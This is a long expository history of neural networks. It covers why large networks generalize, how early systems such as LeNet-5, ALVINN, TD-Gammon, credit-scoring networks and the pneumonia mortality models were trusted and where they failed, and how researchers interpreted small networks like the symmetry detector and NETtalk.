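In a comment printed beside theirs, Breiman wrote that statisticians would ask a colleague "what's your data model?", while neural network practitioners would ask "what's your accuracy?" People who judged a method by its error rate could make progress without answering any of his questions. Researchers are still working on those questions, and *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) repeats the ones about overfitting and local minima as still relevant.

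### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the usual answers to Breiman's first question with an experiment. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained several standard network designs without changing any settings. Because the new labels had no relation to the images, the networks could fit them only by memorizing the label of each image.

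| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorized nearly all the random labels but did no better than guessing on new images, which is 10% accuracy for ten categories. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. The small Inception network could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. When the experimenters randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the network was learning the real pattern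 while memorizing the false labels.

This counts strongly against any explanation that depends only on a network's design. The small Inception network has the same VC dimension in both runs, yet it gets about 86% of new images right in one and about 10% in the other. Hornik and colleagues had already proved that there are weights that memorize a whole training set. The new finding was that ordinary training reaches such weights easily.

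The small Inception network reached most of its test accuracy without regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay that restrain a network from overfitting. The accuracies in the table come from networks trained without it. Adding weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images helped more, bringing it to 89.31%. Regularization had a stronger effect on the small AlexNet, which failed to learn the random labels when trained with weight decay.

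Zhang and colleagues suggested that training might favour well-behaved solutions. In a linear model with more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the set with the smallest overall size. That would keep part of Bartlett's idea without an explicit penalty on the weights. But they added that the size of the weights doesn't explain why some designs generalize better than others.

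### Large networks on small data sets

Image collections such as CIFAR10 are large and have few wrong labels, which might make overfitting less of a danger. Olson, Wyner and Berk, in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018), therefore used 116 data sets from fields such as agriculture, credit scoring and health. Half had 601 training cases or fewer. They trained the same network on each data set, with ten hidden layers of 100 units, and did not tune it. On average, the network had 155 parameters for each training case.

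They compared it with a random forest, a method that combines the answers of many decision trees (500 here) and had done best in an earlier comparison on these data sets. The forest was more accurate on 72 of the 116, but its average advantage across all 116 was only 2.4 percentage points. Adding dropout, a form of regularization that turns off randomly chosen units during training, narrowed the gap by less than one point, to 1.5. A user who followed Sarle's advice to add units until overfitting began would never have tried a network this large, yet it was nearly as accurate as the best standard method.

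Olson and colleagues proposed that a large network works like a random forest, by averaging many parts that make different mistakes. In one test, they generated 400 points, gave some of them misleading labels, and trained a network that fit them all. They split its last hidden layer into eight overlapping sub-networks. Each sub-network also fit every training point and scored between 79% and 82% on new points, while the whole network scored 85%. The best possible score was about 90%. Averaging clearly helped in this case, but on a real credit dataset the best sub-network did better than the whole network, so averaging is unlikely to be the full explanation.

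### A preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for the answer in the functions that networks tend to compute. They used a task small enough to count the possibilities, yes-or-no functions of seven on-off inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. If a network trains on 64 of these combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 quintillion) fit them perfectly but differ on the other 64. A learner that picked one of those functions at random would do no better than chance on the combinations it hadn't seen.

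When experimenters repeatedly gave an untrained network random weights, it computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They measured a function's complexity by how much a compression program could shorten the list of its 128 outputs.

This preference for simple functions has to be strong to matter, because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. Descriptions of 20 bits can specify about a million functions, and descriptions of 30 bits about a billion. If each 30-bit function is only ten times less likely than each 20-bit function, the 30-bit functions are still a hundred times more likely as a group. If each is a thousand times less likely, the two groups are about equally likely, and ordinary networks were close to this balance.

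The experimenters could weaken the preference by widening the spread of the starting weights. The networks still learned all 64 training examples, but they did significantly worse on the other examples when the target function was simple. When the target was very complicated, both kinds of network did poorly. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the supposed cause and generalization got worse. Large starting weights also disturb training in other ways, as the manuals warned, and those effects might have contributed to the result. Mingard and colleagues partly answered that worry by predicting the main trends from randomly sampled weights, without using gradient descent.

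But seven inputs are very few, and nobody can count the functions available to a network that classifies photographs. Mingard and colleagues wrote that there was "no consensus" on why large networks work so well. They also distinguished why such networks generalize at all from why some change of design or training setting makes them generalize better. Practitioners mostly want to know the second, which researchers usually don't understand well either. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the basic questions, including the absence of overfitting, as "largely unresolved".

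### Parameters, local minima and stopping

Researchers have not agreed on how to count a network's effective parameters. Many changes to a large network's weights barely affect its answers, so a count that ignores those changes is much smaller than the total number of weights. But the random-label experiment casts doubt on whether a network design has a single effective count, because the same design needs little of its capacity for one set of labels and a great deal for another.

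Theorists have made more progress on local minima. A network with more weights than examples resembles a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. The single equation w₁ + w₂ = 1, for example, has a line of solutions, and a search starting anywhere in the plane has one nearby. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) argues that large networks likewise have broad regions of equally good weights, often the best possible, and that gradient descent is very likely to find them. The exclusive-or network that occasionally got stuck in 1986 had few extra weights. This account is plausible and fits how easily networks learn random labels, but it isn't a general proof. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still lists good local minima among seven key open problems.

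For linear models, exact solutions show that training too long does the most harm when the model has about as many free parameters as there are training examples, and less harm when the model is much larger. Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping could help on ImageNet when they used no other regularization, but not necessarily on CIFAR10. Users therefore still decide when to stop mostly by watching the error on held-out examples, as they did in 1995.

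### The case for a theory of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that these partial results are starting to form a scientific theory. All fourteen authors work on or near such theory, so one would expect them to be hopeful. But they acknowledge that people still discover training methods largely by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They give five lines of evidence that this will change.

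Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If hidden units pass on their totals without applying an S-curve, the network can compute only linear functions, but its weights still affect one another during training. Under suitable starting conditions, such a network learns the strongest pattern linking inputs to outputs first, then the weaker ones in order. Real networks also often learn simple patterns first. Networks that keep their curves have no unified theory yet, and existing results cover only special cases.

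Other networks become simpler to analyze when theorists imagine infinitely many hidden units in each layer. If the weights start at the usual scale, each one hardly changes during training, but these small changes together alter the output. If theorists scale the output down more, the weights must change more to compensate, and the hidden units learn to respond to patterns in the data. Simon and colleagues consider this second version more realistic, because a network whose hidden units barely change cannot learn features.

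Researchers have also found simple laws by measurement. A language model's error falls along a predictable curve as its size, its training data and the amount of computation grow, although nobody can reliably calculate the steepness of that curve in advance. Another law involves the 2/h limit on the learning rate ε, where h is the curvature of the error. When researchers trained typical networks on all the examples at once, the largest curvature rose until it was near 2/ε and then stayed there. Theorists can now explain much of why it stops rising, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

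Theory has been most practical for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Theorists have worked out how to scale several of these settings with a network's width, so that engineers can tune a small model and use nearly the same values for a large one. The derivation assumes infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at real sizes.

Networks of different designs often end up alike. Two kinds of image generator, given the same random noise, produced nearly identical pictures. This similarity suggests that one explanation might cover many systems, but how similar two networks look inside depends partly on the measure used.

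Skeptics can object that capable people have sought a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that there are now many more theorists, with far more systems to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair reason not to give up, but it gives no positive reason to expect success. Another objection is that the solvable networks are primitive next to a language model. Simon and colleagues concede that a full account of language models will take considerable time, but they hope for useful theories of separate parts in the meantime.

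The objection that we need a theory of data is harder to answer. No learning method can generalize on arbitrary data, so the success of neural networks must depend on some structure that photographs, speech and text share. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of training needs a theory of that structure, and list it among their open problems. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of what a capable network contains comes from the world, a theory that ignores the structure of the data would leave out most of what the network has learned.

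Even with both theories, we would not automatically know what a particular network had learned. Simon and colleagues say that a mechanics of training would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. For exclusive-or, a complete theory might predict how quickly the error falls and how often training produces a hidden unit that comes on when neither input is on. Someone would still have to look at the network's weights to learn whether a given run had produced that unit.

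## Networks in use: how systems were trusted without being explained

In June 1996, American banks began using a neural network to read the amounts on cheques. No theorem guaranteed its accuracy, and training, rather than its makers, had determined what its hidden units responded to. The banks relied on test results and on clerks who read the cheques that the machine rejected. That was enough for cheques, but lenders had to give reasons to the borrowers they refused. In medicine, one group of researchers decided that good test results did not make a network safe to use on patients.

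### Reading cheques

The network was LeNet-5, the digit reader from AT&T, and it was one part of a larger system. LeCun (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describes how the system turned a picture of a cheque into an amount:

1. Conventional image analysis picked out the areas that might hold the amount. This was hard on business cheques, which also carry dates, cheque numbers and other strings of digits.
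2. Another program cut each area into pieces of ink in many alternative ways, because one piece might be a whole digit or half of one.
3. LeNet-5 scored each piece as each of 95 printable characters, or as rubbish.
4. A grammar of valid amounts removed the readings that could not be sums of money.
5. The software chose the reading with the best total score.

The engineers could therefore explain most of the system, and only the third step depended on tens of thousands of trained weights. They had chosen to let training determine the features. In LeCun's view, designing features by hand relies on the "probably incorrect" assumption that a person can capture everything relevant in the image.

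The system could also reject a cheque. It compared the combined score of all the readings that gave its chosen amount with the combined score of all the valid readings. If, to use made-up numbers, $75.00 has 97% of the total, the system accepts it. If $75.00 has 55% and $15.00 has 43%, the cheque goes to a clerk. The banks had worked out that a machine would pay for itself if it read half of the cheques with an error rate below 1%.

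| | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' threshold | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Previous system | 68% | 1% | 31% |
| System with LeNet-5 | 82% | 1% | 17% |

With the new system, clerks had to read 170 cheques in every thousand instead of 310, and the number of errors stayed the same. LeCun gives only part of the credit to the network, which was bigger than the previous one and had more training data. The new system also made better use of the grammar and was easier to adjust.

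The last two rows come from a test on 646 business cheques with machine-printed amounts, so they don't show how well the system read handwriting. An error rate of 1% on 646 cheques is only about six errors, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. But the banks also had the results of an independent test in 1995, in which companies that build such systems for customers found that this reader beat its commercial rivals. NCR, a maker of bank machines, put it into its products, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

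A system with a 1% error rate still misreads the amounts on 10,000 of every million cheques. The banks could accept this because they knew roughly what an error cost, and because anyone could later check the correct amount on the cheque.

### A road-following network and a backgammon player

A network that steers a vehicle can't refer difficult bends to a person for review. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a road-following network, in the late 1980s. It received a coarse camera picture of 30 by 32 pixels, and each of its 30 output units stood for a steering direction. A later version had only four hidden units and about 4,000 weights. It learned in a few minutes from a person's driving. Because a good driver rarely drifts out of the lane, Pomerleau's software also shifted copies of each picture to simulate drifting and paired them with the steering that would bring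 the vehicle back.

Pomerleau tested ALVINN by letting it drive, with a person ready to take the wheel. It steered for 90 miles on a public highway and reached speeds of 70 miles an hour. He also examined its hidden units. When he trained the network on roads of one width, the units responded to whole roads in particular positions, and when the width varied, they responded to single road edges.

Even with this knowledge, he did not foresee a fault that he described to the journal *Nature* in 2016. On a drive in 1991, the vehicle swerved when it came to a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. He tested the network on different pictures and worked out that it had been using the grass beside the road as a guide, and the bridge had no grass. Driving on grassy roads would not have revealed the fault, however many miles the vehicle covered.

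Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, by having it play against itself. Its network estimated the chances of winning from a position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. One version had 198 inputs, 80 hidden units and about 16,000 weights, and trained on 1.5 million games. It then played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point overall. Forty games is a small sample for a game with dice, but expert players also studied its moves.

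Some of TD-Gammon's moves went against accepted practice. With an opening roll of 2 and 1, it chose a different move from most experts. Players could compare the two moves by playing on from each position thousands of times with random dice, which required no knowledge of the network. TD-Gammon's moves won more often, so tournament players changed their openings. Tesauro also published the weights of two hidden units, one that seemed to respond to chances in a race and one to chances of attack, but this was not why players adopted the moves.

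### Reasons for a refused loan

Since the 1970s, American law has entitled people who are refused a loan to specific reasons, so a lender can't justify a refusal by citing its model's low average error. Under the regulations, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. Lenders that added up points on a scorecard could easily provide them. They found the items on which the applicant had lost the most points and reported them as standard phrases with code numbers, known as reason codes. A network with hidden units doesn't assign fixed points to each input, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

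Bigus (1996) distinguished two uses of a credit network in *Analyzing Neural Networks for Decision Support*, a textbook for business users. When the network acts as a loan officer, what matters is more profit and fewer losses, but people who use it to help them make decisions need to know which factors most influenced its output. He suggested varying one input from its minimum to its maximum while holding the others at their average values, and watching the output. IBM's software for building networks also drew pictures of the weights, and some developers tried to label the hidden units by watching when they became active. Looking inside a network was thus an ordinary feature of a commercial product, though Bigus called finding out what a network had learned one of the most difficult parts of using one.

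Bigus's method shows how much an input matters in general, but a refused applicant wants to know what mattered in one case. Curt Levey of HNC, a company in San Diego, applied for a patent on a method for this in 1991. Levey, in *Neural network having expert system functionality*, uses a loan network with 13 inputs, three hidden units and one output as his example. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the applicant's data and note the output. Above a chosen threshold, the decision is to approve, and otherwise to decline.
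2. Take one known input and treat it as unknown, which usually means replacing it with the average value.
3. Recalculate the output. The change is that input's contribution to the decision, and it counts as positive if the real value pushed the output towards the decision that the network gave.
4. Restore the input and repeat the calculation for the others.
5. Multiply all the contributions by the same number, so that the largest becomes 100, and sort them. The user sets a level below which contributions are ignored, such as 20.

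Here is an invented applicant with an output of −0.30, where the threshold is 0 and the decision is therefore to decline.

| Input replaced by its average | New output | Contribution to declining | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 0.10 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Time at job | −0.14 | 0.16 | 40 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −0.26 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Time in credit file | −0.42 | −0.12 | −30 |

The lender would give overdue payments and time at job as its reasons. It would leave out inquiries, which fall below the level of 20, and time in the credit file, which counted in favour of approval. Each contribution takes little computation because changing one input involves only six of the 42 weights in Levey's network, three into the hidden units and three out of them.

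These contributions are true of the network, because they come from its own arithmetic. They explain why it gave a particular output, at least in comparison with an average value. But they do not describe the mechanism, because they leave out what the three hidden units do. Two networks that always give the same outputs would produce the same contributions, even if they worked as differently as the two exclusive-or networks in the opening section.

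Changing one input at a time can also hide important inputs, as with the duplicate temperature readings. Suppose a network declines anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or an overdue debt, and an applicant has both. Replacing either one with an average value barely changes the output, so both contributions are close to zero, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. The scaling can then put a trivial input at the top of the list. If time at the current address changes the output slightly more than either of them, its contribution becomes 100.

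Levey had a second method that handles this case better. It calculates the highest and lowest outputs that any values of the unknown inputs could produce. If the decision is the same across that range, it is certain. The method then treats more and more of the known inputs as unknown, starting with the least important, until the decision is no longer certain. The remaining known inputs, plus the last one removed, are sufficient for the decision. (Levey also used such sets of inputs to turn a network into if-then rules.) For the applicant with two problems, the method would keep at least one of them. But it might report only the debt, and an applicant who paid it off would be refused again because of the bankruptcy.

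Reasons also don't show whether a decision was right. Levey's network was trained on earlier applicants whose loan outcomes were known, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a network wrongly refuses a kind of applicant who would have repaid, the lender has no repayment records from them to reveal the mistake, even though the reasons given for each refusal may accurately describe how the network decided.

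### The pneumonia study

Many pneumonia patients can recover at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is more comfortable. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and send the low-risk patients home.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% had died. Their neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The other methods included logistic regression, which works like a network with no hidden units, and a program that learned if-then rules.

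For each model, the researchers counted how many of the patients with the lowest predicted risk had died. Among the lowest-risk 30% or so, the share was below 1.5% for every model. No two models differed by more than one percentage point at any cutoff from 10% to 60%. The researchers estimated that showing a reliable difference from logistic regression would take at least 27,000 patients, and over two million in some comparisons. They also wrote that it is difficult to tell what a trained network has learned by inspecting it, or to add medical knowledge that is missing from the training data.

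Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later described the networks' accuracy more favourably. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), he, Lou and colleagues called neural networks the most accurate models in the 1990s study. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one set of patients, but the difference was only about 0.02 on the set described above.

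*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) compared 11 models on the project's smaller set of patients, with 1,601 for training and 686 for testing, and a neural network did best. How much accuracy doctors would lose by choosing a simpler model therefore depended on the data. *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery* (Tu, Weinstein and McNeil, 1998) found almost no loss. Its neural network scored 0.78 and a simple regression 0.77, and the two models' predictions were very similar.

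The rule-learning program revealed the problem with the pneumonia networks when it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the team asked the doctors about this rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

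Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records learns a risk of 5% for asthmatics and ranks them among the safest patients. The held-out test confirms the 5% figure because the asthmatics in the test set also had intensive care. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends home the asthmatics, who most need treatment, and their risk rises to 20%.

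Holding out more patients for testing could not have exposed this error, because every patient in the 1997 study was in hospital and the records included no one treated at home from the start. The model correctly predicted who would die under the existing treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Cooper and colleagues recognized that good results on old records were not enough, and wanted the predictions carefully validated, preferably in randomized trials.

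In Caruana's account, the team found the asthma pattern in the rule program and reasoned, without inspecting the neural networks, that these more accurate models must have learned it from the data too. That was very likely, but the team could also have checked it without any knowledge of the hidden units, by switching the asthma entry in a patient's record from no to yes and seeing whether the network's predicted risk fell.

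The team also knew several ways to correct the networks, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about other patterns that the networks might have learned and the rule program had missed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive intensive treatment and so look like low-risk patients in the records. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) asked what "bad patterns" would remain after they had fixed the asthma problem. Because of this worry, the project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see the weight and change it.

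This argument is stronger against some faults than others. Switching each of the 46 patient variables in turn would take little time, and a doctor reading the results would probably question the one for asthma. But a harmful pattern might depend on two or three inputs together, and there are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 combinations of three. Someone can test a network for any particular fault, but it isn't practical to test for every fault nobody has thought of.

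### The same patients in 2015

Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the data on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each input, as in the readable method that Sarle had contrasted with neural networks, and they added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A person could view each of the model's 56 terms as a graph. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it nearly closed the networks' earlier lead on these data.

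The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A doctor could delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, and leave the rest of the model alone. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, and the team suspected that these patients, too, get treatment sooner and more aggressively. Nobody in the original project had recognized either pattern.

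In another graph, heart rate appeared to make no difference to predicted risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The team found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might be an accident of the model, but the team could not tell which explanations were right.

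The re-analysis supports Caruana's story, because a different model found the same asthma pattern in the data. The further suspicious patterns also justify the team's fear that asthma was not the only problem. This support is important because the story is a participant's recollection, published about twenty years later in a paper that promotes a readable method, and Caruana had an interest in showing that such methods were needed.

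Caruana and colleagues' work also shows that people can miss faults in a model they can read. In the 1990s, the team preferred logistic regression because people could inspect it, but questions about lung disease and chest pain arose only with a different model, drawn as graphs. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading these graphs as evidence of causes, because adding or removing an input and retraining the model can change the graphs of related inputs.

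### The network that detected the weather

A much more famous story about hidden faults has far less evidence behind it. In the usual version, the American army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on photographs held out from training but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

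Details such as the weather, the number of photographs and the army change from one telling to another. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions and traced them back through the decades, but he found no report of an experiment with this result. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did describe a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs, but they reported no confusion with the weather.

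The story is best treated as a legend. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later offered an origin for it. He recalled a talk in Los Angeles, around 1960, about a network that could tell pictures of a field with tanks from pictures of one without. He had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory is right, people later retold his objection as a finding.

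The fault it describes is real, though. ALVINN's reliance on grass is an example from the period when many of the retellings appeared. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognizing the hospital helped a network predict the diagnosis.

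### What testing, rejection and human review can miss

A held-out test can measure how often a network is wrong on cases like those in the test, and people can run the test without understanding the network. Doctors rely on similar grounds when they use medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. But the test cannot expose a misleading clue present in both the training and the test data, such as grass beside every road. The overall result can also hide a serious fault in a small group. A pattern that affects one patient in a thousand would involve only about four of the 4,352 test patients, too few to change it noticeably.

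The test also assumes that using the network won't change what it predicts. A cheque for $75.00 is still for $75.00 after a machine reads it, so the test error is a fair guide to the error in use. But a patient's chance of survival depends on the treatment, which the pneumonia model was meant to change.

A reject option catches cases in which the network's scores are close, such as a badly written 7 that could be a 1, but it doesn't catch mistakes made with a high score. The asthmatic patients would have looked like clear cases of low risk, so a model set to refer doubtful cases to a doctor would not have referred them. Levey's measure of certainty has a similar limit. His example network gave one approval a certainty of 100%, which meant only that the two missing entries on the form couldn't change the decision. The same approval scored 13.4% on a separate scale for the strength of the decision.

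Human review is more useful when the reviewer can tell that an answer is wrong. A clerk can compare the network's answer with the cheque itself. A doctor who sees a low predicted risk for one patient has nothing similar to compare it with, and even the patient's death wouldn't prove the prediction wrong, since some low-risk patients die. The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma problem because they saw a general rule, which they could compare with their medical knowledge.

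A surprising answer may be either a fault or a discovery. TD-Gammon's opening moves looked wrong to experts but turned out to be good, which players confirmed without risk to anyone by playing out the positions thousands of times with dice. The doctors could not test the surprising answer about asthmatic patients this way, because they would have had to send those patients home and see how many died.

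## Studies of what small networks had learned

A bank could use LeNet-5 for years without anyone finding out what its hidden units responded to. The psychologists and computer scientists who revived neural networks in the 1980s had more reason to study what their networks had learned, because many of them hoped that networks would help explain how people read and speak. They began with networks small enough that they could examine every weight.

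### The symmetry detector

The clearest result came from the 1986 network for mirror symmetry. Its input is a row of six digits, each 0 or 1, and its output should come on only when the row reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on all 64 possible rows and printed every weight. One of its two hidden units had these weights from the six inputs, in order:

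14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The first and last weights have the same size and opposite signs, as do the second and fifth, and the third and fourth. Two 1s in a mirrored pair of digits cancel and two 0s contribute nothing, so a symmetric row always gives a total of zero.

The other 56 rows must not give zero, and this is where the sizes matter. They are very nearly 3.6 times 1, 2 and 4. Let a be the first digit minus the sixth, b the second minus the fifth, and c the third minus the fourth, so that each is −1, 0 or 1. The total is then about

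3.6 × (4a − b + 2c)

For this to be zero, 4a must equal b − 2c. But b − 2c always lies between −3 and 3, while 4a is −4, 0 or 4, so a must be 0. Then b = 2c, which is possible only if b and c are both 0. All three pairs then match, and the row is symmetric. Sizes in the ratio 1:2:3 would fail, because mismatches in the two smaller pairs could cancel a mismatch in the largest.

An asymmetric row can still give a negative total, which leaves the first hidden unit off. The second hidden unit turns on for these rows, because its weights are almost exactly the first unit's with the signs reversed.

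| Row | First hidden unit's total | Second hidden unit's total | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 110001 | −3.6 | 3.6 | no |
| 110100 | 3.4 | −3.5 | no |
| 101010 | 25.0 | −24.9 | no |

These totals leave out the biases. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off when their total is zero. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, so it is on when both hidden units are off. Each hidden unit connects to it with a weight of −8.8, so one that is fully on lowers the output unit's total, including the bias, to −2.4 and turns it off.

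Reversing an asymmetric row flips the sign of both hidden units' totals, so each unit detects exactly half of the 56 asymmetric rows. If either unit were removed, the network would wrongly accept 28 of them. The paper doesn't include this ablation, but the network has only 17 weights and biases, so a reader can work out the result by arithmetic.

The three researchers had not planned this design either. In their book chapter of the same year, *Learning Internal Representations*, they wrote that they were surprised that two hidden units were always enough, and that the solution was much more elegant than those they had considered. They had also not thought of the counting solution to parity.

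### Different solutions in different runs

An informal online replication, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, tested whether other training runs would produce the same weights. It trained a network of this design from 30 random starts. Twenty runs solved the task, and 17 of those had weights close to the ratio 1:2:4, although the pair with the largest weights varied. The other three solved it with different proportions. The ratio 2:3:4 would also work, for example, but it takes larger weights to keep the totals equally far from zero. The replication used inputs of −1 and 1 and a higher learning rate, so its success rate doesn't directly apply to the original.

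In the 1986 chapter, training produced much more varied solutions to the task of telling a T from a C. Each letter was made of five squares and could appear in any of four orientations, anywhere on a grid. Each hidden unit received input from a three-by-three patch of squares, and all the hidden units had to share the same weights. Different runs produced at least four kinds of detector, including ones that responded to the protruding end of the T, to vertical bars and to diagonal bars.

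In the most common and least obvious solution, every hidden unit was on unless the letter touched its patch. A T touches 21 patches and a C only 20, because the C is more compact, and the output unit distinguished the letters by that difference of one patch. A person who had studied only the protrusion detector would have explained one network correctly but not the others.

The chapter also notes that its examples of readable units are unusual. Much more often, especially when a network has more hidden units than it needs, the individual units are "not readily interpreted", and only the pattern of activity across them has a clear meaning.

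### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tried to interpret a network trained on facts about family relationships. He invented two families of 12 people, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same structure. Each fact linked two people by a relationship. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, the network had to turn on the output units for Margaret and Jennifer.

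Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. The 24 person units fed into six hidden units, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers. The 12 relationship units fed into another six hidden units, and two further hidden layers combined the results.

To find out what those numbers meant, Hinton drew a diagram of the weights. Each hidden unit had a panel with one rectangle per person. The rectangle was white for a positive weight and black for a negative one, and its area showed the size of the weight. He placed the English people above their Italian counterparts. The first unit's weights depended mainly on nationality. The second unit's weights depended on generation, with intermediate values for the middle of the three, and the sixth unit's depended on the branch of the family. Most units other than the first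 had similar weights for counterparts, so the network represented both families in nearly the same way.

None of the six person units in Hinton's network distinguished men from women. He suggested that the network didn't need them to, because a relationship word such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the relationship units encoded this. He expected that the person units would have been more likely to encode sex if the network had also been trained on a relationship such as "spouse", which doesn't determine the sex of the answer. This makes his explanation testable, since someone could retrain the network with such a relationship added.

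He had also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so weights that did little to reduce the error decayed toward zero. The readable network took 1,500 sweeps through the data, while 573 were enough to reach a negligible error without the shrinking.

The network's answers gave some support to Hinton's reading. He trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. In every test case, it slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family. This kind of mistake would be expected if shared descriptions of the two families were affecting its answers.

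Four facts make a very small test, however. Hinton ran the procedure twice, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. The better-known paper with Rumelhart and Williams mentions only a network that got all four. According to the notes filed with Hinton's data, *Kinship domain (relational)* (1990), the computer scientist Ross Quinlan later repeated the experiment 20 times with FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, and it got 78 out of 80 right. Hinton's seven out of eight is too small a sample for a fair comparison, but Quinlan could read his program's rules without a weight diagram.

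### NETtalk and clustering

Weight diagrams became impractical as networks grew. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) introduced NETtalk, which had 18,629 weights and biases, over a thousand times as many as the symmetry detector. NETtalk received seven letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one. It needed the neighbouring letters because they can change how a letter sounds, as with the c in "cat" and "city".

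Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied the activity of the 80 hidden units instead of the weights. About a fifth of the units were strongly active for any given letter. A few units had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several patterns, so the researchers compared whole patterns of activity. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as c pronounced as "s", they averaged each hidden unit's activity over all the pairing's occurrences. This gave 79 pairings with 80 numbers each.

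They then grouped the pairings by hierarchical clustering. This method joins the two most similar lists of numbers into a group, then keeps joining the closest items or groups until everything is in one tree. Suppose there are only two hidden units, with average activities of 0.9 and 0.1 for b, 0.8 and 0.2 for p, and 0.1 and 0.9 for a. The distance between b and p is 0.14, while a is 0.99 from p and 1.13 from b, so the method joins b and p first and then adds a.

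The main division in NETtalk's tree separated vowels from consonants. The vowel pairings grouped mostly by letter, and the consonant pairings more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starts. The trees were much the same even though the weights were completely different, so the finding was about how the networks grouped letters and sounds, not about particular units.

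They also damaged the network by adding a random amount, positive or negative, to every weight. The weights averaged about 0.8 in size, yet random changes of up to 0.5 had little effect, and larger changes worsened the pronunciation only gradually. No single unit or connection was essential. When they retrained a damaged network, it recovered much faster than it had first learned.

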